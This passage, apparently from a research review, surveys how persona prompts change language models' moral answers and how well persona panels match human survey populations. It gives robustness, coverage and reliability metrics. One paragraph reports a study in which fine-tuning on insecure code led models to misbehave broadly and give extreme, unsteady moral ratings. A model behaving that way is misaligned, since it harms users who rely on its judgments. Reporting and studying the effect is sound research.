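A persona prompt supplies a fixed description that stays in place from one pair to the next, so it can show whether the hidden rankings are there to be selected. Suppose a researcher has fitted the mixture to a model without a persona, and $P^{(k)}_{xy}$ is the probability that component *k* gives for a pair. If a persona *q* works by selection, it changes only the weights:

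$$P_{xy}(q) = \sum_k \pi_k(q)\, P^{(k)}_{xy}.$$

A persona that selects one ranking pushes that ranking's weight close to 1. The model's answers should then match that ranking on every pair, and most of the inconsistency explained by the mixture should disappear. If the persona instead leaves the weights roughly unchanged, the model will be about as inconsistent as it was without the persona, and adding that persona to a panel does not add a new respondent.

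A third possible result is that a persona's probability falls outside the range of the components, which selection can't cause. If every component gives a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 that the athlete should die instead of the executive, and a persona gives 0.9, then the description has produced a view that the unprompted model's components don't contain. This could easily happen with character descriptions that state a conviction.

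The test needs more than the seven wrongs used in the five-model study. Seven wrongs give 21 pairs, but three components with coin tosses have 23 free parameters, so different sets of hidden rankings could fit the same probabilities equally well. Two components with coin tosses have 15. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry components without coin tosses can be recovered in all but exceptional cases. For larger mixtures, Chawla and colleagues rely on simulations and on having 1,225 pairs.

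Their existing data would allow a small first trial. Four of the eight conditions include a role-play line, so a researcher could fit the mixture separately to the conditions with and without it and see whether the line changes the weights or the rankings.

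## How personas change moral answers, and how steadily

A panel is useful only if its personas differ from one another and each answers steadily. Four studies measured one or both of these on moral questions, and their results range from large effects to almost none. All four included OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't fully explain that range.

### Politics compared with age and gender

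Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each persona prompt named a single attribute ("You are a conservative person") and told the model to mirror that persona's knowledge and abilities. The 14 personas formed seven opposed pairs based on age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and culture.

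For each persona, Kim and colleagues estimated nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old or humans over pets. A preference is the difference between two probabilities of being spared, so it runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. They then measured how far apart two opposed personas were:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} \left(v_i^{(1)} - v_i^{(2)}\right)^2}$$

Here $v_i^{(1)}$ and $v_i^{(2)}$ are the two personas' values for preference *i*. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, which could come from a gap of 0.16 on all nine preferences or a gap of 0.48 on just one. Social status accounted for much of this distance. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, and the progressive persona reversed the preference that the model had without a persona. No other pair of personas moved GPT-4o's answers nearly as much.

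The human figures came from the 463,675 users of the original Moral Machine experiment who also filled in a demographic survey. Their answers differed most by age and gender, and barely between conservatives and progressives. No human group reversed any of the nine preferences. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 changed their answers more than GPT-4o did under the other personas, and about a fifth of their decisions went against the human ones.

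A persona didn't reliably bring GPT-4o closer to the people it described. Without a persona, the model's preferences were a distance of 0.85 from those of the human participants as a whole. With one, they were within 0.85 of the matching human group in only six of 14 cases, and the progressive persona was the furthest away, at 1.16. GPT-3.5 did better, moving closer in 13 of 14 cases. The Llama 2 results are hard to interpret because the model gave a usable answer to only 7% of the dilemmas as a conservative and 6% as a religious person. With about 600 usable answers for estimating nine preferences, sampling error alone could put the religious and non-religious personas roughly 0.3 apart.

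The human distances compare averages of very large groups, in which most differences between individuals cancel out. So the study shows that models exaggerate the gap between political groups, but not that a panel of personas is more varied than a crowd of people. For political surveys, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation among simulated respondents as among real ones, while simulated members of the same party differed too little. The models may also separate the wrong groups. On Moral Machine dilemmas, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found mostly weak or negative correlations between how much two human groups disagree and how far apart a model places their personas.

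The persona's age and gender had almost no effect on ratings in a study of whistleblowing, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026). In its scenario, a physician called Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing a health insurer for services never provided, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, the authorities or a national newspaper. Five models rated Bauer's motives and character from 1 to 6 while answering as a German of a given age, gender and student status. An age difference of 15.7 years changed the average rating of any motive by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. In GPT-4o, neither this age difference nor being a student changed any motive rating by more than 0.04 points. By comparison, GPT-4o rated Bauer's sense of duty 3.62 points higher when Bauer reported the fraud than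 when Bauer kept quiet.

These small effects could be accurate. The published human data don't include each participant's age, so Wu and Dreher couldn't check whether older people judge the case differently. The ratings also had little room to rise, because between 45% and 71% of responses, depending on the model, gave the maximum score to all three statements about duty.

The whistleblowing panel still looked varied. The 200 responses that a model gave in each condition contained between 151 and 200 distinct patterns of answers to the 28 questions, though random draws can also produce distinct patterns.

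In a follow-up study, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) calculated the average rating directly from the token probabilities of Gemma 4 12B, a Google model, instead of sampling answers. They ran two separate sets of 200 personas per condition, and the two runs' ratings agreed to within 0.04 points. Two groups of 200 people, with ratings as scattered as those in the human data, would often differ by 0.1 points. The personas seem too alike for the choice of personas to matter much.

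### More or less blame for the same person

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* used more detailed descriptions, combining demographics with ideology and personality. Its 131 dilemmas come from a web forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong. The researchers chose disputes that had divided human readers. Four models, each given the same 500 personas, rated blame from 1 (the person who posted) to 5 (the other people). The human average on this scale was 3.

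Personas changed how strongly GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick blamed the author, but every group of personas averaged on the same side of the scale, below 3. Ideology and personality had the largest effects, and social class had no statistically significant effect. Authoritarian right-wing personas blamed the author most, and libertarian left-wing personas least. Qwen3 was an exception because it blamed the other people more often.

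This result describes averages over 131 disputes, but individual verdicts did change direction. In a check with 100 personas, GPT-4o's ratings had a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.19, so many must have been above 3. The second half of *Synthetic Socratic Debates* depended on such reversals, since it made pairs of personas argue about disputes on which they initially disagreed. A researcher who compares wrongs in pairs needs the individual verdicts, which an average over many disputes can hide.

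Taking a side in the dispute had a larger effect than most descriptions. GPT-4o's average rose to 3.30 when the researchers told it to imagine being the author and fell to 1.82 when they told it to imagine being the opponent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar without personas. Retelling everyday dilemmas from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, while superficial edits changed 7.5%. The models also changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when they judged the same text again, so if one verdict in 20 changes under a persona, the persona may have had no effect.

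### Measuring spread and steadiness separately

To tell a persona's effect from this background noise, a researcher has to repeat each question under each persona. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) did this in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* with 15 models and 100 character descriptions. Each model answered the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times under each persona, one question per prompt, giving 30,000 answers per model. Each answer rates, from 0 to 5, how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong or how far the respondent agrees with a moral statement.

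Let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average rating that persona *p* gives to question *q*, and let $\sigma_{pq}$ be the standard deviation of its repeated ratings. Moral robustness, *R*, is the inverse of the average variation within a persona:

$$\bar{\sigma} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}||\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{\bar{\sigma}}$$

where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of personas and $|\mathcal{Q}|$ the number of questions. A robustness of 10 means that repeated ratings typically vary by a tenth of a point. Moral susceptibility, *S*, is the spread between personas. For each question, it takes the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings around their common mean $\bar{\mu}_q$, and then averages over the questions:

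$$\tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq} - \bar{\mu}_q)^2}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_q \tau_q$$

| Family | Models | Robustness, *R* | Variation within a persona, 1/*R* | Susceptibility, *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 92–108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 2 | 10–28 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 5 | 10–14 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 2 | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
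| DeepSeek | 2 | 3.3–4.1 | 0.25–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 2 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about 33 times as robust as the least robust ones, while the most susceptible model was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least. Robustness and susceptibility were almost unrelated across models (correlation −0.03), so a model can respond strongly to a persona and still answer steadily when given it.

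Some personas changed the order of moral concerns as well as the ratings. Without a persona, the 15 models on average rated fairness highest, at 4.41, and purity lowest, at 1.95. Under one of the 100 personas, authority came first at 4.58, purity second at 4.40 and fairness last at 3.61. A panel needs personas that change the order in this way if it is to produce several different rankings.

Costa and colleagues attribute robustness to the later training that each company gives its models, because the model's family accounts for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of robustness. They attribute susceptibility to the initial training on text, which is similar across companies. This second conclusion is less secure, because family accounts for 54% of the variation in susceptibility. That share isn't statistically significant with only 15 models in six families, but this doesn't show that family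 makes no difference. An earlier abstract, also titled *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, reported that larger models were clearly more susceptible. The later version reports only a mild tendency (*p* = 0.15).

The robustness figures also depend heavily on the temperature, which Costa and colleagues set at 0.1. Suppose a persona at a temperature of 1 gives a rating of 3 with probability 0.70 and a 4 with probability 0.30. At 0.1, it gives a 3 about 9,998 times in 10,000, and the standard deviation drops from 0.46 to about 0.01. As the temperature approaches zero, robustness grows without limit. For the five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues could calculate the effect of temperature from token probabilities, and the order of the models stayed the same over the range they studied. They couldn't do this for the other families, so some of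 the difference between companies might come from how each company's service handles temperature.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Persona | Question | Effect of the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | One attribute | Choose who dies | Large for politics, with one preference reversed |
| Costa and colleagues | A character | Rate moral considerations and statements | Standard deviation of 0.66 to 1.04 between personas |
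| Wu and Dreher | Age, gender, student status | Rate a whistleblower's motives | At most 0.22 points for 15.7 years of age |
| *Synthetic Socratic Debates* | Demographics, ideology, personality | Rate who is to blame | Degree of blame changes more than its direction |

A political label or a character implies moral convictions, while an age reveals very little about a person's morals. This difference explains most of the pattern in GPT-4o, whose answers changed a lot with the persona's politics in the car dilemmas and hardly at all with age or student status in the whistleblowing case.

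How much a persona changes the answers also depends on the question. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found that persona prompts barely changed the answers to most questions in a large US survey but distorted a few badly. In the moral studies, the answers that change are those to questions where the persona's description is obviously relevant, such as questions about social status for a conservative. Llama 4 Scout's susceptibility was only 0.32 on questions about harm and 0.34 on fairness, so it must have averaged about 0.89 on loyalty, authority and purity. Nearly every character opposes cruelty, but characters can easily disagree about obedience. They have little to disagree about in the whistleblowing case, because almost all the models treat reporting fraud as a duty.

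Even a persona's explicit moral views may have little influence on answers to questions that don't involve those views. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) gave simulated chief executives scores on the moral foundations and posed dilemmas about sacrificing some people for others. The scores explained no more than 1.5% of the variation in the answers, about as little as in humans. The answers were steadier when the prompt included all of an executive's scores than when it included one at a time.

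The response format can make the same shift look large or small. Suppose a persona lowers the probability of choosing the first option from 0.55 to 0.45. If the researcher records only the more likely answer, the verdict reverses. If another persona lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90, the recorded verdict stays the same, even though the odds have fallen from 99:1 to 9:1. A rating scale would show a change of degree in both cases, unless the ratings were already at the end of the scale. So a forced choice is most sensitive to personas where the model is nearly undecided.

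That makes closely matched wrongs attractive for a panel, but also makes the answers fragile. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* found that models changed their verdicts most often in ambiguous cases, where they were also least consistent with themselves. Order effects are also strong in these cases. A persona may therefore be least steady on the questions it can influence most.

### When a persona counts as a distinguishable respondent

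The two spreads can be combined into a single figure. If τ is the standard deviation between personas on a question and σ is the standard deviation of repeated answers within a persona, then

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With a spread of 0.6 between personas and 0.3 within them, the reliability is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09) = 0.8, so 80% of the variance among single answers comes from the descriptions and 20% from chance. If the researcher ran the whole panel twice, the two sets of answers to that question would correlate at about 0.8. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, two personas picked at random would come out in the same order both times in about 80% of cases. Averaging four runs per persona cuts the chance variance to a quarter and raises the reliability to 0.94.

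A researcher needs to run each persona several times to separate the spread between personas from the spread between runs of the same persona. With one run each, a model that ignored its persona prompts but varied by 0.3 from run to run would show a spread of 0.3 between "respondents". Averaging ten runs per persona would shrink that false spread to about 0.1.

Putting 1/*R* and *S* into the formula gives about 0.87 for Grok 4, 0.98 for GPT-4o and over 0.99 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are rough because the formula needs average variances, while *R* and *S* are based on average standard deviations. The difference can be large. If 70% of answers never vary and the other 30% have a standard deviation of 1, the average variance is 0.30, but squaring the average standard deviation of 0.3 gives only 0.09. The reliability in the example would then be 0.55, not 0.8. Costa and colleagues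 have published their raw answers, so anyone could redo the calculation with average variances.

A high reliability may also reflect how the researcher chose the personas. In *Stable Personas* (2026), differences between personas accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and variation between conversations for 6.8%, which gives a reliability of 0.93. But the study deliberately spread its personas widely by having them express a trait at different intensities. Personas with similar views would give a lower reliability even if each were just as steady.

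The reliability figure doesn't show how many different respondents the panel contains. If half the personas rate a wrong at 2.0 and the other half at 3.2, the spread is 0.6 and the reliability is still 0.8, but the panel contains only two views. Political personas could easily produce this split. This matters for the Condorcet paradox test because a panel with only two rankings can't produce a majority cycle. Unless the two groups are equal in size, the larger one wins every pair on which they disagree. The researcher therefore needs to compare whole answer profiles as well as calculating the reliability of single answers.

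Personas can be recognisable from their writing without differing in their moral answers. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a trained program correctly identified which of 43 personas had written a post or comment 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. This shows that the descriptions affect the text, but the program may recognise a persona by its job or hobbies. A farmer and a violinist could still rank harm, cheating and disloyalty in the same order.

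A wider spread of answers also doesn't always mean a better panel. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave four models further training on computer code with security flaws, which makes models behave badly in many unrelated ways. Susceptibility rose by an average of 70%, so the personas seemed to differ more, but robustness fell by 75% and the answers became cruder. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%. In 109 of 3,000 combinations of persona and question, its repeated ratings differed by at least four points out of a possible five, which had never happened before the training. Robustness also fell by 60% after training on harmless code, so much of the unsteadiness came from the extra training itself.

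### Steadiness has limits as a standard

All the repeats in the robustness figures used identical wording. Within-persona consistency also covers different wordings and option orders, which would add variation. If rewording the question contributed a standard deviation of 0.4, alongside the 0.3 from repetition, the reliability in the example would drop from 0.8 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.16), or 0.59. The published figures are therefore upper limits for anyone who plans to vary the wording.

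People's ratings of sacrificial dilemmas correlated at only 0.66 from one week to the next, so perfect reliability isn't the aim for simulated respondents. The persona variation in the Claude models is a hundredth of a point, much smaller than any human participant would produce. Raising the temperature would add variation, but not necessarily on the questions where people waver.

For choices between two wrongs, the same calculation uses probabilities. If persona *p* picks the first wrong with probability $P_p$, the variance between personas is the variance of $P_p$, and the variance within them is the average of $P_p(1 - P_p)$. Suppose half the panel picks the first wrong with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The variance between personas is 0.16 and the variance within them is 0.09, so the reliability is 0.64. If every persona picks it with probability 0.9, the variance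 between personas and the reliability are both zero, even though each persona is quite consistent.

None of these figures shows that a persona's choices are transitive. Neither ratings nor vote totals can reveal a cycle. A persona might rate harm at 5, cheating at 4 and disloyalty at 3 every time, yet judge disloyalty worse than harm whenever it compares the two directly. People's moral preferences can reverse similarly when the form of the question changes. The car dilemmas were forced choices, but Kim and colleagues used them to estimate nine general preferences and didn't check any persona's choices for cycles.

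A persona can be perfectly steady and still intransitive. If it repeats the same cycle of choices every time, its answers don't vary, so its robustness would be infinite.

### Whether the effects carry over to new questions

A researcher who has found steady, distinct personas on one set of questions might hope that they will behave the same way on another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested part of this with small open models. For each of 57 attributes, such as risk tolerance, they changed one persona statement and measured how the model's choice between answers A and B shifted:

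$$d = \ln\frac{P(A \mid v_i)}{P(B \mid v_i)} - \ln\frac{P(A \mid v_j)}{P(B \mid v_j)}$$

where $v_i$ and $v_j$ are two values of the attribute, such as high and low. If a high tolerance for risk gives A a probability of 0.73 and a low one gives it 0.50, the effect is about 1.

They measured each effect in seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model trained only to predict text and a version with further training. They used 181 questions to estimate the factor by which that training multiplied each attribute's effect in each type of task, then used these multipliers to predict the effects on 45 new questions. Separate multipliers predicted the effects better than one common multiplier in six of the seven pairs, but the improvement was modest and statistically significant in only two. In one model, OLMo-3, the first stage of further training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations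 of attribute and task, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three types of task.

This is a narrower kind of generalization than a persona study needs. Zhou and colleagues predicted the effect on a new question by first measuring the effect on that same question in the base model. Their results show that the influence of training follows a pattern across questions, but not that a persona's answer about cheating predicts its answer about disloyalty.

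The patterns also didn't transfer well between models. When Zhou and colleagues took the multipliers from one pair of models and adjusted only their overall size for another pair, the predictions were worse than with a single common multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. When the wording of the prompt changed, new estimates predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt, or the country in the description, often did little harm to the predictions.

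When Zhou and colleagues put a single trait into a full profile of a person, its effect in the base models shrank to between 2% and 10% of what it had been alone. A trait that raised the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.73 alone would raise it only to between 0.505 and 0.525 within the profile. Effects this small are sensitive to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and larger models with more training may preserve more of the effect. Still, the finding weakens the case for describing each respondent in detail, because each conviction in a fuller description may have less influence on the answer.

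A persona can shift a model's answers strongly but in the wrong direction. On US survey questions, the models predicted which of two human groups would agree more in only 57% to 70% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time. In six of eight comparisons between versions of a model, the version that reacted more to personas matched the human answers less well. Zhou and colleagues could largely remove this disadvantage by adjusting the temperature to fit human data, but temperature only changes how confident the answers are, so it can't correct which group leans further towards a given answer.

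## Persona populations compared with human populations

A panel of consistent, clearly distinct personas can still be very different from a human population. The personas may cluster in one part of the range of human opinion, or combine opinions that nobody holds together. Either fault can change the result of a test for cycles.

### A population as a cloud of points

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested whether very detailed descriptions produce a varied population. They drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, religion, politics, hobbies, criminal record and the levels of five personality traits. After they removed impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, 1,144 personas remained. These personas are a stress test and don't match any country's population.

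Eight models each answered as all 1,144 personas. Most are small or medium-sized open models, four have extra training for role play, and none is a leading general-purpose model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Each persona took a 44-question personality test, rated who was to blame in the 131 forum disputes from *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, and introduced itself in free text. The human answers came from 2,058 Americans and covered only the personality test, so the moral results compare models only with one another.

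A respondent's 44 answers define a point in a space with 44 dimensions, and a population forms a cloud of such points. Coverage is the share of people who have a persona nearby:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{dist}(h_j, G) \le r_k(h_j)\big]$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of people, *G* is the set of personas, and $\text{dist}(h_j, G)$ is the distance from person *j* to the nearest persona. A persona is "nearby" if it is no further from person *j* than that person's *k*-th nearest human neighbour, who is at distance $r_k(h_j)$. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

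Uniformity shows whether the personas spread out or form clumps. Xiao and colleagues pick *m* personas $g_t$ and *m* random locations $z_t$ in the region that the personas occupy, and measure how far each is from its nearest persona:

$$H = \frac{\sum_t \text{dist}(z_t, G)}{\sum_t \text{dist}(z_t, G) + \sum_t \text{dist}(g_t, G)}$$

In a clumped population, every persona has a close neighbour but most random locations are far from any persona, so *H* approaches 1. Personas scattered evenly but irregularly give about 0.5, and personas on a regular grid give less.

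Complexity estimates how many independent ways the personas differ. If the search radius around one persona doubles, the number of neighbours roughly doubles when the personas lie along a line, quadruples on a flat sheet, and grows about a thousandfold in a ten-dimensional cloud. With $r_\ell$ as the distance to the $\ell$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

$$\text{complexity} = \left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{r_k}{r_\ell}\right)^{-1}$$

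In a high-dimensional cloud, the *k* nearest neighbours are all about equally far away, which makes the logarithms small and the estimate large.

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity, *H* | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
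| Qwen3-30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| HER-32B (role play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

The human coverage of 1.00 comes from comparing people with themselves, so a fresh human sample would score slightly lower. Personas from seven of the eight models clumped more than people did and varied in at most about half as many ways. Xiao and colleagues call this loss of variety persona collapse. MiniMax-M2-Her's personas are evenly spread and differ in many ways, but hardly any resembles a person, which is why all three measures are needed.

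When Xiao and colleagues increased the panel from 50 to 1,100 personas, coverage and complexity rose slowly but stayed far below the human figures. The clumping got worse, and most new personas were close to existing ones.

Llama-3.1-8B's coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 after extra role-play training on literary characters. Switching off reasoning in Qwen3-32B left its coverage at 0.64.

### Variety and noise in the moral answers

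Xiao and colleagues calculated how many of the five ratings a panel effectively used on each moral dispute. If $p_c$ is the share of personas that choose rating *c*, this number is $1/\sum_c p_c^2$, which is 1 when every persona gives the same rating and 5 when all the ratings are equally common. Qwen3-4B averaged only 1.20, and all 1,144 personas gave the same rating on 17 of the 131 disputes. CoSER-Llama-8B averaged 4.27, though it had chosen the middle option 84% of the time on the personality test.

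CoSER-Llama-8B's personas gave diverse moral ratings, but random ratings would score even higher on diversity. Xiao and colleagues describe repeated samples only for the self-introductions. There, differences between personas accounted for 28% of the variation in CoSER-Llama-8B's language, and differences between three texts by the same persona accounted for the rest. If its moral ratings are similarly noisy, much of their variety does not come from the persona descriptions. In paired comparisons, this kind of noise would give many individual personas cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and would leave the majority's verdicts close to a tie.

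The persona's political ideology explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variance in moral ratings. With four ideologies and 1,144 personas, even randomly assigned labels would explain 0.26% (3/1,143) on average. Only Llama-3.1-8B (0.4%) and Qwen3-4B (0.5%) were clearly above that.

This seems to contradict *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, where ideology had one of the largest effects on ratings of the same disputes. But that study compared averages over 131 disputes, which can reveal a shift that is tiny in any single answer. The new personas each have 26 attributes, and Zhou and colleagues found that a trait loses most of its influence when it is part of a full profile. Xiao and colleagues' prompt also tells the model to judge as an impartial observer, which may discourage it from taking the persona's side.

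Without human ratings, nobody can tell whether 0.5% is too low. Politics may explain very little about how people judge a quarrel between flatmates. Adding political labels to long descriptions won't necessarily give a panel builder different moral answers.

### Faithful personas with exaggerated traits

Each description assigned a low, neutral or high level of each personality trait. Xiao and colleagues measured fidelity as the rank correlation between the assigned level and the persona's score on the test. They also measured the gap between the average scores of high and low personas, in within-group standard deviations. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a gap of more than 6 standard deviations. Qwen3-32B had the highest fidelity, 0.94, and the largest gap, 13.7.

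Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with ordinary human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5 and with a convention that calls 2 "huge". That comparison is too strict, because the high and low personas are meant to be opposites. A fairer one would compare people who score in the top third on a trait with those in the bottom third. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap between those two groups is about 4.1.

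Models with gaps between 7 and 14 still exaggerate by this standard, but a panel doesn't need to exaggerate to follow its descriptions closely. Sorting people into thirds by their own scores also gives a rank correlation of 0.94, so a panel could follow its descriptions as closely as Qwen3-32B did with a gap less than a third as large.

These results come from the personality test, so we can only infer that moral convictions behave the same way. Kim and colleagues' political personas differed more than real conservatives and progressives do, which suggests that moral convictions might. If so, a panel of personas with strong convictions will tend to split into a few blocs.

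### From each person to the nearest persona

*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of whole respondents. It uses 100 questions from the World Values Survey, answered by 2,594 Americans, and 100 from the American National Election Studies, answered by 5,453. It treats all of a respondent's answers as one profile and measures the distance between two profiles as the average difference per question. For ordered answers, the difference is a fraction of the scale. For unordered answers, it is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

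Let $d_{H \to G}$ be the distance within which 95% of people find their nearest simulated respondent, and $d_{H \to H}$ the distance within which 95% find their nearest fellow human. Let $d_{G \to H}$ be the distance within which 95% of simulated respondents find the nearest person. Kumagae and Kaneko define

$$\text{respondent coverage gap} = \frac{d_{H \to G}}{d_{H \to H}}, \qquad \text{off-support ratio} = \frac{d_{G \to H}}{d_{H \to H}}.$$

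The respondent coverage gap and the off-support ratio should both be close to 1 if the simulated respondents are as good as another human sample. Suppose 95% of people have another person within a distance of 0.20, but the distance has to increase to 0.25 before 95% have a persona within it. The respondent coverage gap is then 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. If 95% of the personas have a person within 0.16, the off-support ratio is 0.16/0.20 = 0.8. Such a panel has contracted, meaning that its personas are close to typical people and unusual people have no close match. An off-support ratio well above 1 means some personas have profiles far from any person's.

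Unlike coverage in the personality study, the gap measures how far away the missing personas are. It also uses the 95th percentile instead of the average, which puts more emphasis on the people with the worst matches.

Kumagae and Kaneko divided people into hundreds of groups that share up to eight attributes, such as women in their thirties, and compared 100 people from each group with 100 simulated members. The model answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the persona's earlier answers. Three statistical baselines, fitted to the human answers in each group, provided a yardstick:

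- Independent draws take each answer at random from the human frequencies for that question, ignoring all the other answers.
- A two-class mixture assumes two types of respondent, each with its own frequencies.
- A Gaussian copula draws correlated random numbers and converts them into answers, so that each question keeps its human frequencies and pairs of questions keep roughly their human correlations.

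| Source of the respondents | Coverage gap, values survey | Off-support ratio, values survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Two-class mixture | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
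| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |

All six language models did worse on both surveys than a method that treats each answer as independent of the others. The personas from Gemma, Gemini and Llama varied less than real people do, while the other three models produced personas whose answers were far from any real person's on the election survey.

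The baselines have an unfair advantage because they were fitted to the same people used to test them. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore refitted them to 100 other people from each of the larger groups. The language models still did worse than independent draws, except that Llama-3.3-70B nearly tied on the election survey (1.273 against 1.272).

The choice of the 95th percentile matters more, because for the median person in the values survey, Gemma, Gemini and Llama produced a closer match than independent draws did. These models represent ordinary people reasonably well but fail to represent unusual ones.

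The models' combinations of answers contain real information. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the frequencies on each question, the models' coverage gaps on the values survey fell to between 1.13 and 1.15, just below the 1.16 of independent draws. Because the frequencies were now equal, only the combinations could have produced that advantage. The copula had a much larger advantage, with a gap of 1.04.

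### Reasoning, larger models and a longer memory

Kumagae and Kaneko ran further tests on a subset of the groups to see whether better settings would close the gap. In this subset, independent draws scored 1.16 on the values survey and 1.27 on the election survey, and the copula scored 1.04 and 1.09.

More reasoning reduced GPT-5.4-nano's gap from 1.27 to 1.21 on the values survey and from 1.39 to 1.25 on the election survey. Most of the reduction came from turning reasoning on at all. gpt-oss-20b benefited slightly on the values survey and not at all on the election survey at the highest setting. Replacing the small OpenAI and Google models with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the gap by 0.07 to 0.13 in three of four cases and raised it by 0.02 in the fourth.

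Both changes also moved the panels towards contraction. GPT-5.4's off-support ratio on the election survey was 0.84, compared with 1.19 for the smaller version. A stronger model may produce fewer strange respondents without representing more of the unusual people in the human population.

Showing each persona all of its earlier answers, instead of up to three, lowered the gap for every model on both surveys. Only Gemma on the values survey (1.11) and Llama on the election survey (1.16) fell significantly below independent draws. In a study of cycles, though, a long history brings back the drawbacks of a running conversation.

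Raising the temperature added variety but hardly changed the coverage gap, and it moved some models' personas further from people. Larger panels narrowed the gap only slowly. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, the three open models in this test still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the values survey. A rough extrapolation suggests they would need more than half a million to close the gap. No setting beat the Gaussian copula with the same number of simulated respondents.

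### Wrongs that every persona rates alike

Unlike these two studies, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* compares moral answers with human ones in detail. It uses 19 questions about whether an act is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-5.4 answered 30 times as each of 2,012 personas, each based on 14 demographic facts about one respondent in Singapore.

All 60,360 simulated answers were the same on each of seven of the 19 questions, those about benefits fraud, theft, taking bribes, wife-beating, violence against other people, terrorism and political violence. Human respondents mostly condemned these acts too, but not unanimously. Their answers on benefits fraud averaged 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Averaged over the 19 questions, the simulated standard deviation was about 22% of the human one when the model answered in several separate prompts, and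 about 20% when it answered everything in one. The exception was the question on homosexuality, where the figures were 70% and 66%.

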